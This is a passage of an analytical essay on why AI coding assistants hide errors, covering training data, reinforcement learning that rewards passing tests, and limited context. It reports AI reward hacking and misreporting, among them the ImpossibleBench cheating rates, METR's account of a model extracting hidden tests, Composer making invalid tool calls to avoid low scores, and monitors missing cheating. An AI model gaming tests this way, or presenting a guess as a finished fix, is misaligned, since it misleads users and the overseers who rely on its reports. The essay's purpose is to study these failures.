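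Even if the counts are exact, they don't show that one swallowed error leads to the next. A model that put a `try` around every button handler by default would produce hundreds of them in a large interface file without copying any. To tell the difference, researchers could give an agent the same bug in two copies of a project, one with swallowed exceptions and one with careful error handling, and compare the patches. The order in which the `try` blocks appear in a project's commit history would also help.

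### Training on AI-written code

Feedback would also occur more slowly through training, as assistants write code, some of it ends up in public projects, and later models learn from it. *AI Is a Mirror of Our Engineering Culture* warns that this is degrading the training data. It cites a 2024 Nature article by Shumailov and colleagues, which found that models collapse if they train repeatedly on the output of other models. Rare patterns disappear first, and the output becomes more uniform. *AI Is a Mirror of Our Engineering Culture* also cites a 2025 conference paper in which models collapsed when only 0.1% of the training data was machine-made.

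According to the article, both studies concerned text and images, and code may fare differently because compilers and test suites can reject bad examples. Those checks work reasonably well against code that doesn't run, but poorly against error suppression, because code that swallows an exception compiles and often passes the tests. A filter that kept only programs that finish without an error would remove the original invoice program and keep the harmful fix.

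The article's evidence on code is about how assistants affect projects. It cites a Carnegie Mellon study of 807 repositories that adopted Cursor, in which warnings from code scanners rose by about 30% and complexity by about 41% relative to similar repositories. It also cites figures from GitClear, a company that analyses code changes, in which copied and pasted code rose from 8.3% to 12.3% of changes between 2020 and 2024. If these figures are right, the code available for training has got worse in some respects, but they do not show that any later model got worse by learning from it.

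By a rough calculation, the effect on error suppression would probably be small at first. Suppose AI-written code contains 40% more suppressed exceptions than human code, as in Parris's scan, and makes up 42% of the training data, the article's estimate of the AI-assisted share of newly committed code. The average rate would then be 0.58 × 1 + 0.42 × 1.4, or about 1.17 times the human rate. The true increase would probably be smaller, because datasets also contain decades of older code.

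### Can copying explain a change between models?

An increase of 17% could help account for the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 in Twiss's experiment, although it looks far too small and both models presumably learned from much of the same public code. If a model nearly always gives its most likely answer, a shift from 45% to 55% in the underlying probability is enough to change that answer from one model to the next. A change in the data could therefore have led GPT-5 to invent a column, though so could almost any other change in its training.

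Better memory may be another link, since a model that remembers more code will reproduce more of the bugs in it. But Guo and colleagues found no steady rise across OpenAI's models. The share of buggy lines that exactly matched the old bug was 51% for GPT-3.5, 38% for GPT-4 and 83% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also reproduced more of the corrections than either older model.

Imitating the code they read during a session could make newer assistants worse even if the models stayed the same. Agents read more of a project than chat models do, and projects now contain more AI-written code. This imitation can't explain Twiss's result, because his models had no project to read.

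Training after pretraining is a stronger candidate. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of research on faults in generated code, lists it among the influences on what a model writes, alongside the prompt, the tools and the way the system picks tokens. In the experiment by Improta and colleagues, Semgrep flagged 7.09% of the functions that DeepSeek-Coder wrote before any further training, and 2.16% after about two days of training on cleaned code with three ordinary graphics cards. If so little training can cut the rate of flagged code by more than two thirds, the much longer training that commercial models receive, including any that rewards them for code users accept, could presumably raise it.

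Some developers release a model both as it was right after pretraining and in its final form. Researchers could give both versions the same broken programs and count how often each hides the error. If the pretrained version hid it as often as the final one, the habit would have come from existing code, while a much lower rate would mean it came from later training.

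## Does training reward code that hides errors?

Reinforcement learning that rewards passing tests favours code that hides errors whenever that code passes more often than a real repair. Older repair programs produced much the same result without a language model. It is less certain that this explains the behaviour of commercial models, because their developers publish little about the tests used in training. Some training also rewards code that users accept, and users may accept a fix that only looks right.

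### From test results to habits

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) describes one way to produce training tasks. An agent removes a feature from a working project with many tests, and the model being trained has to reimplement it. A repair task can take the same form, with a bug in place of the missing feature.

The model makes several attempts at the task, and the training system runs the tests on each. In the simplest scheme, an attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The system then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make outputs like the high-scoring attempts more likely.

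One common family of methods relies on the policy gradient theorem, which Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, state as follows:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the situation (the project and the request), a for an attempt, π for the probability that the model makes that attempt, and R for the attempt's score. J is the average score, which training is meant to raise, and E means an average over many attempts. Training calculates the change in the weights that would make each attempt more likely, then applies that change in proportion to the attempt's score.

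A patch's quality affects the update only through its score, so if the harmful invoice fix passes the tests, the update won't favor the real repair.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model can respond to a difficult bug in three ways. It can try a real repair, which passes the tests 30% of the time because the cause is hard to find. It can hide the error, which passes 60% of the time. Or it can stop and report that the cause is unknown, which always scores 0. At the start of training, the model tries a real repair in 60% of its attempts, hides the error in 10% and stops in 30%.

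Out of 100 attempts, 18 real repairs and 6 hidden errors pass. A simple training method keeps those 24 attempts and trains the model to respond in the same proportions, so the next round has 75% real repairs and 25% hidden errors. Repeating this gives:

| | Tries a real repair | Hides the error | Stops | Attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 10% | 30% | 24% |
| After round 1 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 38% |
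| After round 2 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 42% |
| After round 3 | 43% | 57% | 0% | 47% |
| After round 4 | 27% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| After round 5 | 16% | 84% | 0% | 55% |

The ratio of hidden errors to repairs doubles in every round because hiding an error passes twice as often as repairing it. Repairs become more common at first, but only because the model no longer stops. The share of attempts that pass by repairing the bug ends at about 5%, down from 18%. A developer who watched only the pass rate would still see steady improvement, because it rises throughout. Real training changes the model in smaller steps, but in the same direction.

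If a further check catches half of the hidden errors and scores them 0, hiding an error passes 30% of the time, the same as a real repair. Training then favors neither, but hiding's share still rises from 10% to about 14% as the model learns not to stop. The check has to catch more than half of the hidden errors to make them rarer relative to real repairs.

If a real repair passes with probability r and hiding the error passes with probability h, the check must catch more than 1 − r/h of the hidden errors. For a harder bug, where r is only 10% and h is still 60%, it must catch more than 83%.

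The developer could also give stopping a positive score. Without the extra check, that score would have to exceed 0.6 to beat hiding the error, and the model would then score higher by giving up on bugs it could have repaired. With a check that catches three quarters of hidden errors, hiding one scores only 0.15 on average, so a score of 0.2 for stopping would beat it and still leave a real repair as the best option.

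### Deletion without imitation

The three repair programs that Qi and colleagues re-examined had not learned from anyone's code, so they had no bad habits to copy. Nearly all the patches that really did pass amounted to a single deletion, or to an inserted command that made the program leave a function or exit early:

| System | Patches that passed | Equivalent to one deletion | Defects with a correct patch |
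|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 110 | 104 | 2 of 105 |
| RSRepair | 44 | 37 | 2 of 24 |
| AE | 27 | 22 | 3 of 105 |

That is 163 of 181 patches, or 90%. Kali, which could only delete code, matched AE. Each produced correct patches for 3 defects and passing patches for 27.

In a typical case, one test exposed a bug in a feature that no other test used, so deleting the feature made the failing test pass without making any other test fail. In libtiff, a library for image files, a safety check sometimes fired when it shouldn't have. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole from an earlier version that let attackers run their own code. Patches for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

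The scoring was even weaker for the programming language PHP, because the script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched version. A patch that crashed the script could therefore count as a success. GenProg had reported 196 patches for PHP, but only 29 really passed.

For most defects, only one test failed before the repair. A patch that fixed half the problem scored no better than no patch, so the search had little to guide it towards a real repair. Pass-or-fail scoring of language models has the same weakness.

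Another cause, besides weak tests, was that a correct patch was often outside the range of changes these systems could try. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) reports that two newer systems found correct patches for some of the same defects, and that none of the three older systems could have produced those patches. In the calculation, r was zero for those defects, so any deletion that passed would win. Language models can write a much wider range of repairs, so the pressure towards deletion is weaker for them.

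Deleting code can also be a correct fix. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) describes a bug in a PHP function that compares text. The developers fixed it by removing an `if` statement, and Kali found an equivalent patch.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often language models cheat on tests they cannot pass honestly. To build their benchmark, *ImpossibleBench*, they had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict each task's written description. In the "one-off" version, one expected answer is wrong, such as 3 where the description implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, the original test remains and a second test requires a different answer for the same input.

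Zhong and colleagues instructed the model to follow the description, leave the tests unmodified, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. Any model that passed had therefore broken the instructions, and they call the share of passes the cheating rate. They used 103 single-function puzzles from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real problems in public Python projects. For the SWE-bench tasks, they discarded altered tests that either the original fix or the unchanged code could pass.

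GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50%, and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, 49%. In two set-ups with 349 conflicting tasks each, GPT-4.1 cheated so rarely that the researchers had only 13 runs to classify.

GPT-5 cheated more than GPT-4.1, a difference in the same direction as in Twiss's experiment with the missing column. Part of the gap may reflect ability, since the rate counts only successful cheating and GPT-4.1 is the weaker model. But changing an expected value in a test file doesn't take much skill. Among Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Newer models therefore don't always cheat more, even though the stronger models in the study generally did.

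When Claude models cheated on the conflicting tasks, they mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used more varied methods. In one task, the tests required an error code to equal two different pieces of text, and GPT-5 created a value that counted as equal to any text. Other solutions checked for the test's input and returned the expected answer, much like inserting an invented default.

### What the instructions changed

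The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often models cheated on the puzzles. With the loosest prompt, which asked the model to implement the function, pass all the tests and leave them unmodified, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting puzzles. The strictest prompt, which told the model to stop if it found a flawed test and not to tailor the code to it, lowered GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, but o3's only to 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks, a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

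Giving models a formal way to stop worked better on the SWE-bench tasks. In the main experiment, the model had to continue for a fixed number of turns, with feedback after each failed submission. When Zhong and colleagues let models end the run by submitting a phrase that called for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero for the models they tried, but also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks.

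GPT-5 could evidently recognise many of the impossible tasks and report them when reporting ended the run. If a model hid failures only out of fixed habit, giving it this other way to stop shouldn't matter so much. Training may still have affected what GPT-5 did the rest of the time. Zhong and colleagues found that models generally cheated more when they had a full set of tools. They suspect this is because most of the later training takes place with tools, but they didn't test this explanation.

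One of their results fits the calculation poorly. If hiding an error is most advantageous when a real repair is hard, models should cheat more on difficult tasks, but they cheated more on altered versions of easy ones. This is only weak evidence against the reward explanation, because every altered task was impossible to solve honestly. The researchers suggest that an agent may need to understand a good deal of a difficult project before it can take even a shortcut.

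To test automatic monitors, they gave language models records of successful cheating and asked them to identify it. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% of the cases from SWE-bench and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%, although detection reached 86–89% on simpler puzzles. In one case that got past the monitor, Opus 4.1 had justified the wrong behaviour as "backward compatibility", meaning support for older code. If hidden errors are about as hard to spot as this cheating was, a monitor of similar quality would be close to the break-even point in the calculation.

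These rates don't estimate how often assistants hide errors in ordinary chats, because someone who pastes in an error message usually hasn't supplied contradictory tests. They do show that several commercial models from 2025 would violate the instructions to pass a test.

### Cheating by 2026 models

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to uncover information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

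METR doesn't give the cheating rate as a percentage, but it does show how cheating affected its main measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it from more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

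A modest number of cheating runs could have had a large effect on this spread, because discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The spread therefore doesn't mean that the model cheated on most tasks. METR also notes that prompts and task wording can affect the cheating rate. Its agreement with OpenAI required the company to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

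OpenAI's own testing provides somewhat similar evidence. The system card for GPT-5.6, which describes OpenAI's safety testing, reports a greater tendency than in GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent during coding. R&D World quotes the card as acknowledging "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results," though these instances don't show how often the model does so. Fabricating a result is close to what the invoice fix does, since both put an invented value where a real one is missing.

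Cursor observed similar behaviour during training, which is better evidence about causes. In one of the tasks that asked Composer 2.5 to rebuild a deleted feature, the model found a leftover cache, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code. In another, it translated compiled Java files back into readable form to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor discovered these cases with automatic monitoring. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which worked with Cursor on training the previous version, said more generally that "RL is really good at encouraging cheating" in an interview with Sequoia Capital, *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

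These examples show that models in training find ways to score well that the developer did not intend, some of which take considerable ingenuity. None of the examples involves a swallowed exception, but wrapping a line in `try` and `except` takes almost no ingenuity, so a model would probably discover it early if the scoring in a training run favoured it.

### Training on what users accept

Twiss suggested that his results came from training on whether users accept the code, which is a different source of reward. He suspected that beginners accept code as long as it runs, but his experiment could not test this guess.

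At least one company does train on acceptance. Cursor Tab is a feature that suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. To explain the method, Jain and colleagues use a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

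0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward for making a suggestion is positive only if the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it, so the model learns to show nothing when the chance is lower. Cursor's real formula is more complicated and also accounts for the size of the suggestion. After this training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

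The same formula can favour a harmful fix. Suppose, as an invented example, that users accept the `try` and `except` version of the invoice program 70% of the time because the program then runs. They accept only 20% of patches that make the program stop and report the bad row, because it still looks broken. The first patch earns 0.45 on average and the second −0.05. The model would learn to offer the patch that loses the price of the lamp and withhold the one that would have led the user to the bad row.

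In training based on whether users accept suggestions, a rejected suggestion scores lower than no suggestion, unlike in a scheme where a failed attempt and stopping both score 0. This can discourage bad guesses that users recognise, but not those that look good to them.

### Feedback after the edit

Composer, the model behind Cursor's agent, is a closer case than Tab, which mostly completes code and seldom answers bug reports. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes turning users' responses to the current model into rewards and releasing an updated model as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live traffic, the agent's edits remained in the project 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

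These measures are better than a single key press. A user who sees a banner that won't go away may complain or undo the edit, and either response counts against the edit. A silent failure is less likely to prompt either one. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, but a customer might not query the invoice for weeks. Until then, the harmful patch stays in the project and nobody complains, so it looks like a success.

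Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder with real users than on a benchmark, because people who need working code can object to a bad solution. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher score means a better model. But the reward doesn't capture what users want when the code has faults they cannot see.

They also give two examples of Composer exploiting the reward. The training system originally discarded any attempt with an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which spared it a bad score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply, so Cursor changed the reward to stop this.

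In the second case, training on users' reactions produced the opposite of an overconfident first fix. Twiss's mechanism is therefore possible but not inevitable. Small details of the scoring can determine whether a model asks too many questions or too few.

Twiss's guess may not apply to the models he tested. In September 2025, Jain and colleagues at Cursor called the company's frequent training on live user data unusual and wrote that most other providers train on fixed datasets or pay people to label examples. Cursor can't know everything its competitors do, but if they are right, Twiss's guess, taken literally, is a doubtful explanation for GPT-5's behavior. Paid reviewers might introduce a similar bias if they judged code by whether it ran.

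### Inferences from outside the laboratories

Many programmers infer how models were trained from the code the models write. Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI who had left the company, complained on X that language models were "mortally terrified of exceptions", even the least likely ones. He joked about a petition for "improved rewards in cases of exceptions". His explanation clearly involves reinforcement learning, but he began by saying that he didn't know what the laboratories were doing. He understands this kind of training well, so his remark is an informed inference, but it isn't a first-hand account of how the models were trained.

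Training may reward code that hides errors because crashes and failed tests are easy to detect. The model loses its score for those, but not for a wrong value that no test checks. For example, a function might look up a price in a database and, if the lookup fails, log a warning and return 0. If the model has misspelt the name of the database table, every lookup fails. Any test that needs a price would then crash without the fallback. Returning 0 lets some of those tests pass, such as one that checks only whether the invoice shows the customer's name.

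Some tests don't reward the fallback. A test that expects a total of 90 fails with or without it. Other tests require an exception, so code that swallows the exception fails them. One of the SWE-bench tasks in the study by Zhong and colleagues has such a test.

Whether training rewards fallbacks that hide errors depends on the mix of tests. Suppose that in 100 training tasks where an operation fails, 15 have tests that run the failing code without checking its result, 5 have tests that require an exception, and in the other 80 a fallback makes no difference. Adding fallbacks would gain 15 passes and lose 5, so training would encourage them. If the 15 and 5 were swapped, training would discourage them. A laboratory could count these cases in its own training set, but there seems to be no published count.

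A model could learn to write needless fallbacks by imitating bad code, so programmers' observations of them can't show whether training rewards them. A direct experiment would train two copies of one model on the same repair tasks, using ordinary tests for one copy and tests that expose swallowed errors for the other. If training on ordinary tests causes the habit, the first copy should hide errors more often.

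### OpenAI's instructions for Codex

OpenAI clearly knows about the habit. Its *Model guidance* for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in 2026, recommends a prompt for developers who build agents with the model. The prompt forbids broad catch blocks, silent defaults and "success-shaped fallbacks", and instructs the model to pass errors on or display them. It also instructs the model to address the root cause, not just a symptom.

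An instruction like this doesn't show where the habit comes from. OpenAI would have had the same reason to write it whether the model had picked up the habit from public code, weak tests or users' approval. The instruction also doesn't show how often the model hides errors, with or without it. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* says the company refined the prompt using internal evaluations of correctness, completeness and other qualities, but it doesn't report the effect of individual lines.

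Other instructions in the prompt push in the opposite direction. They set the default expectation as "deliver working code, not just a plan", tell the model to make reasonable assumptions when details are missing, and discourage ending with a question unless the model is "truly blocked". An agent that can't find the lamp's price could consider itself blocked and ask, which the prompt allows, or it could decide that zero is a reasonable assumption. Some of the pressure to present a finished fix may therefore come from instructions at the time of use rather than from training.

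Developers can measure this part without access to the training data by giving an agent the same set of repairs with the error-handling lines, without them, and without the lines that push it to act. Zhong and colleagues' results suggest the effect might be large on small problems and modest in real projects.

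## Does the model see too little of the program?

A repair can fail because the model hasn't seen part of the program. Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Skip the Compressor*, gave GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 300 issues from public Python projects. With only the issue text, GPT-5.6 resolved 8.7% and Claude Opus 5 resolved 13.0%. With the files changed by the real fix, they resolved 49.3% and 46.3%. It is less certain that missing code leads models to hide errors, because experiments of this kind count failed repairs without separating hidden errors from other mistakes.

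### Three different limits

A model can miss a fact it needs for three different reasons, which people often treat as one problem. The invoice program might be too large for the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so the prompt leaves out the import step. Or the prompt might include the import step among so much other code that the model doesn't connect it with the error. Or the fact might not be in the code at all. The stray space is in the supplier's file, which may be on a server the assistant can't reach. Logs, live settings, responses from other services, and how a page looks in a browser can also be out of reach.

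A larger context window helps only with the program's size. Windows have grown quickly. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) lists one million tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024, the same for GPT-4.1, and ten million for Llama 4. Many projects are still too big for most of these windows. Yang and colleagues report that the projects in SWE-bench average 438,000 lines, excluding tests. At roughly ten tokens per line, that is more than four million tokens.

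A repair seldom needs that much. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the files to edit averaged about 12,000 tokens per issue, which fits easily in any of these windows. So in practice, the main difficulty the size limit creates is choosing the right files.

### How an assistant chooses what to read

In a plain chat, the user chooses which code the model sees by pasting it in. Some tools instead rank pieces of the project by their similarity to the user's request and put the best matches in the prompt. BM25, a standard method, measures similarity by shared words, while other tools compare numerical representations of meaning. Many agents let the model search for a word, list the files that contain it and open some of them.

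*ContextBench* (2026) measures how well this works. Experienced developers started from the real fix for each of 1,136 issues and traced the code that someone would need to understand to write it. The benchmark then compares this code with what an agent gathered. These are the results for four models on a subset of 500 issues, using a simple agent that works through ordinary shell commands:

| Model | Rounds of reading | Lines per round | Needed lines gathered | Gathered lines that were needed | Issues resolved |
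|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.9 | 119 | 61% | 30% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.4 | 30 | 59% | 37% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 26 | 31% | 53% | 36% |
| Devstral 2 | 22.2 | 12 | 40% | 49% | 40% |

Even the two best models missed about 40% of the needed lines. More elaborate agents didn't reliably do better. Using GPT-5, four of them gathered between 46% and 58% of the needed lines, although three resolved slightly more issues than the simple agent.

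Agents also lose track of code they have already read. In *ContextBench*, each agent had to list the code it considered essential before submitting a patch, and the agents left out some needed code they had opened earlier. On the benchmark's measure of this loss, where lower is better, GPT-5 scored 0.18 and Devstral 2 scored 0.44. The measure may overstate the loss, because a model might still have used code it didn't list.

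Ranking code by its similarity to a bug report can miss the cause of the bug, because the report describes the symptom and may share no words with the cause. Yang and colleagues give an example from DVC, a tool for managing data, in which the report was a short script that ran two DVC commands. BM25 filled the prompt with seven test files that used the same commands and left out the file with the fault. In more than a quarter of the 300 issues, the two methods that ranked small pieces of code showed none of the files that needed editing.

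Searching by name can fail too. An agent that searches for `invoice_total` will find the code that calls the function, but not necessarily the code that builds the items. If the import step copied every field in a general loop, without mentioning `price`, a search for `price` would miss it. The agent would have to trace the items back to their source.

A project's conventions are easy to miss because a bug report rarely mentions them. *PAGENT* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2025) examines 769 failed patches by seven agents that ran on 2024 models. One issue concerned Sphinx, a documentation tool with its own function for creating folders. The real fix used that function, but one agent called Python's general function and another assembled the path by hand. Xue and colleagues can't tell whether the agents had read the Sphinx function and ignored it or had never opened the file.

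The paper's text attributes 47.74% of the failures to a shallow grasp of the surrounding code and 34.84% to poor handling of errors and unusual cases, but the counts in its table give about a third and about 45%, respectively. The exact shares are therefore unreliable, though both problems were evidently common in this sample, which contains only issues that all seven agents had failed to resolve.

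In *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (Anderson, Parker and Tan, 2025), an engineer at a large AI company makes a stronger claim, that AI can't see what a code base is like and so can't follow its conventions. That is true of a model given only a pasted error. An agent can look through the code base, though it may not look in the right place.

In a long session, the agent can replace its older steps with a summary that leaves out earlier decisions. Suppose the user said at the start that an item without a price must stop the import. If the summary includes only that the user wants a reliable import, the model may later add a fallback for missing prices, which the user had ruled out.

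A summary can also work better than the full record. *SWE Context Bench* (2026) tested agents on 99 tasks related to work already done. The agent resolved 26 tasks without any record of that work, 27 with the full record of the right earlier task, and 34 with a summary of it. When the benchmark did not pick out the right summary, the agent resolved 22, fewer than with no record. These differences are small for 99 tasks, and the summaries described other tasks rather than earlier steps in the same session. Still, the results suggest that a summary helps only if it preserves the right facts.

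### How a missing fact makes a default look sensible

Suppose an online shop keeps its delivery charge in a settings file on the live server. The program reads it with this line:

```python
fee = settings["delivery_fee"]
```

One morning the line starts to fail with `KeyError: 'delivery_fee'`, and the owner pastes the error into an assistant. The assistant can read the whole project, but not the live settings. It proposes:

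```python
fee = settings.get("delivery_fee", 0)
```

Python's `get` returns the second value it is given, here zero, when the name is missing. From the code alone, this is a reasonable repair, because many shops deliver for free and might well leave the setting out.

A colleague had renamed the setting to `shipping_fee` the night before, and its value is 6.50. The correct fix is to read the setting under its new name. The proposed patch lets the shop take orders again but makes delivery free, which costs the shop 1,950 in a week with 300 orders.

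A second shop might have the same code and the same error, but its owner has abolished the charge and deleted the setting, so zero is the right answer there. The assistant receives the same prompt from both shops and can't tell them apart, however skilled it is. A larger context window wouldn't help, because the prompt already fits with room to spare. The missing fact makes the default look sensible, but the assistant doesn't have to use it. It can suit both shops by asking for the names in the live settings file, or by making the program stop with a message that lists them.

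### What long inputs do

*Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues, found that models use information in the middle of a long input less reliably than information near the ends, according to a summary by Yang and colleagues.

Chroma tested 18 later models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The company works on retrieval (finding relevant text for a model), so it has an interest in showing that long prompts work badly. In its main experiment, it hid one sentence in a long text and asked the same question about that sentence as the text grew. Accuracy fell as the text got longer, and fell faster when the question was worded less like the hidden sentence. The position of the sentence made no notable difference, unlike in *Lost in the Middle*.

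Accuracy fell further when the text included similar but wrong sentences, such as advice from a professor when the question was about a classmate. Large programs contain many such near matches, such as two functions that both calculate a total. In these tests, GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to reply that they couldn't find the answer.

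Chroma also tested models on 306 questions about long chat histories. Every model did better with about 300 tokens of relevant text than with the full history of about 113,000 tokens. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates it needed, although the dates were there. To the user, this failure looks the same as if nobody had supplied the dates.

None of Chroma's tests involved code. Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues (2025), in *LongCodeBench*, asked models to fix real bugs. Each prompt contained the files that the fix had to change, plus enough random files from the same project to reach a set length. The models produced a patch in one attempt, and it counted as a success if the tests passed:

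| Model | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 19% | 15% | 3% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 6% | 5% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 25% | 22% | 24% | 12% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance had already begun to decline at 64,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's held steady up to 256,000. GPT-4.1 did badly at every length, so something other than length must have been the cause. Each column also uses a different set of 100 bugs, and some sets may be harder than others.

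Rando and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice questions about whole projects, and accuracy didn't fall steadily as the input grew. GPT-4.1 answered 73% correctly at 32,000 tokens and 80% at a million. A model can therefore understand a long input fairly well and still fail to write a working patch from it.

Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*. For 100 SWE-bench issues, they put all the files needed for the fix into prompts of 64,000 tokens. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B resolved 7% and GPT-5-nano resolved none. GPT-5-nano resolved 31% when it worked as an agent in many short steps.

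Both of those models are small, and many of their patches had wrong line numbers or named files that didn't exist. An agent can notice and correct these errors, so the comparison doesn't test length alone. Most agent sessions in the study stayed below 30,000 tokens. Longer sessions failed more often, but as Raju and colleagues point out, harder bugs may take longer.

*WitnessGym* (2026) evaluates a more recent model on a related task, writing a test that exposes a bug. Every bug is a check with its condition reversed, but the amount of code involved in reaching it varies. Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded in 80% of the cases with the least code and 52% of those with the most. The success rate of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by 36 percentage points. In the cases with more code, the agents also had more steps to reconstruct, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of length.

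### Supplying and withholding code

Yang and colleagues provide the most recent evidence on which code to supply. They compared several ways of filling the prompt, with one patch per issue:

| Code in the prompt | GPT-5.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 13.0% |
| Small pieces ranked by shared words | 29.0% | 34.0% |
| Whole files ranked by shared words | 34.3% | 34.0% |
| Files the model chose from a list, plus short excerpts | 43.7% | 46.7% |
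| The files the real fix changed | 49.3% | 46.3% |

In the fourth row, the model read a list of file names and twice named the files it expected to change. The prompt included the files named both times and related excerpts from other files. For each issue, the three rows of selected code had nearly equal token counts, so the differences between them come from the choice of code.

In the row without any code, GPT-5.6 still wrote patches that applied to the project in 42% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 in 81%, though most of these patches didn't resolve the issue. A patch that applies cleanly is therefore no sign that the model has read the program. The instructions asked for a patch, so these results don't show what the models would do if they were free to ask for the code.

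The wording of the code also matters. Some tools shorten a prompt by deleting the words that a smaller model rates as least useful. When Yang and colleagues deleted 20% of the tokens in each line of the chosen code, the share of issues that GPT-5.6 resolved fell by 9.7 percentage points. Many of its patches no longer applied, because the lines they were meant to replace weren't in the real file.

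*On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) compares 61 combinations of information supplied to the model. Adding whole files multiplied the success rate by 15 to 17, to between 56% and 63%. Including files beyond the faulty ones generally helped further, particularly when a language model had chosen them. In *LongCodeBench*, however, success mostly fell as prompts included more random files. The two results are compatible, since a well-chosen file is more likely than a random one to contain the caller or convention that the repair depends on.

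In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, about half of the issues remained unresolved even when the prompt contained the right files. Poor reasoning may not explain all of these failures, because the prompt contained only the files to be changed, and some repairs may depend on code elsewhere or on facts outside the project.

We can only infer how much of this applies to error suppression, because none of these experiments counted it separately. A patch that swallowed an exception and failed the tests would count as unresolved, as would a real fix spoiled by a misplaced bracket. If a patch hid an error and passed the tests, it would count as a success.

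However, poor file selection during training could plausibly strengthen a habit of hiding errors, and that habit could persist when the model later has the right files. An agent that has the file where the error appears, but not the one with the cause, can still wrap the failing line in `try` and `except`, but it can hardly write a real repair. As in the earlier calculation, the less often real repairs pass the tests, the more training favours hiding the error.

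### The missing column

The prompt in Twiss's experiment held only two lines of code, an error message and a short request. It used a tiny fraction of any model's context window, so neither the size of the window nor poor use of a long input can explain why GPT-5 filled the new column with row numbers.

None of the models had the table, which can explain part of the problem. Without it, they couldn't determine whether the column had a different name, had never existed or had been lost in an earlier step. If the prompt had listed the real columns and one was called `idx_value`, the correct repair would have been obvious.

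But GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 lacked the same data and rarely, if ever, invented a substitute. Missing information gave every model the opportunity to make something up, so the difference between them must come from how they responded. DAPLab found that agents failed more often as projects grew, but that doesn't settle whether they saw too little of the program, since a larger project makes it harder both to find the right file and to use it.

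GPT-4.1 usually answered with code that printed the table's column names, which was a practical response to missing data. The user only had to run the code and paste the output into the chat to supply the fact that the first prompt lacked.

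## Why does the model offer a guess as a finished fix?

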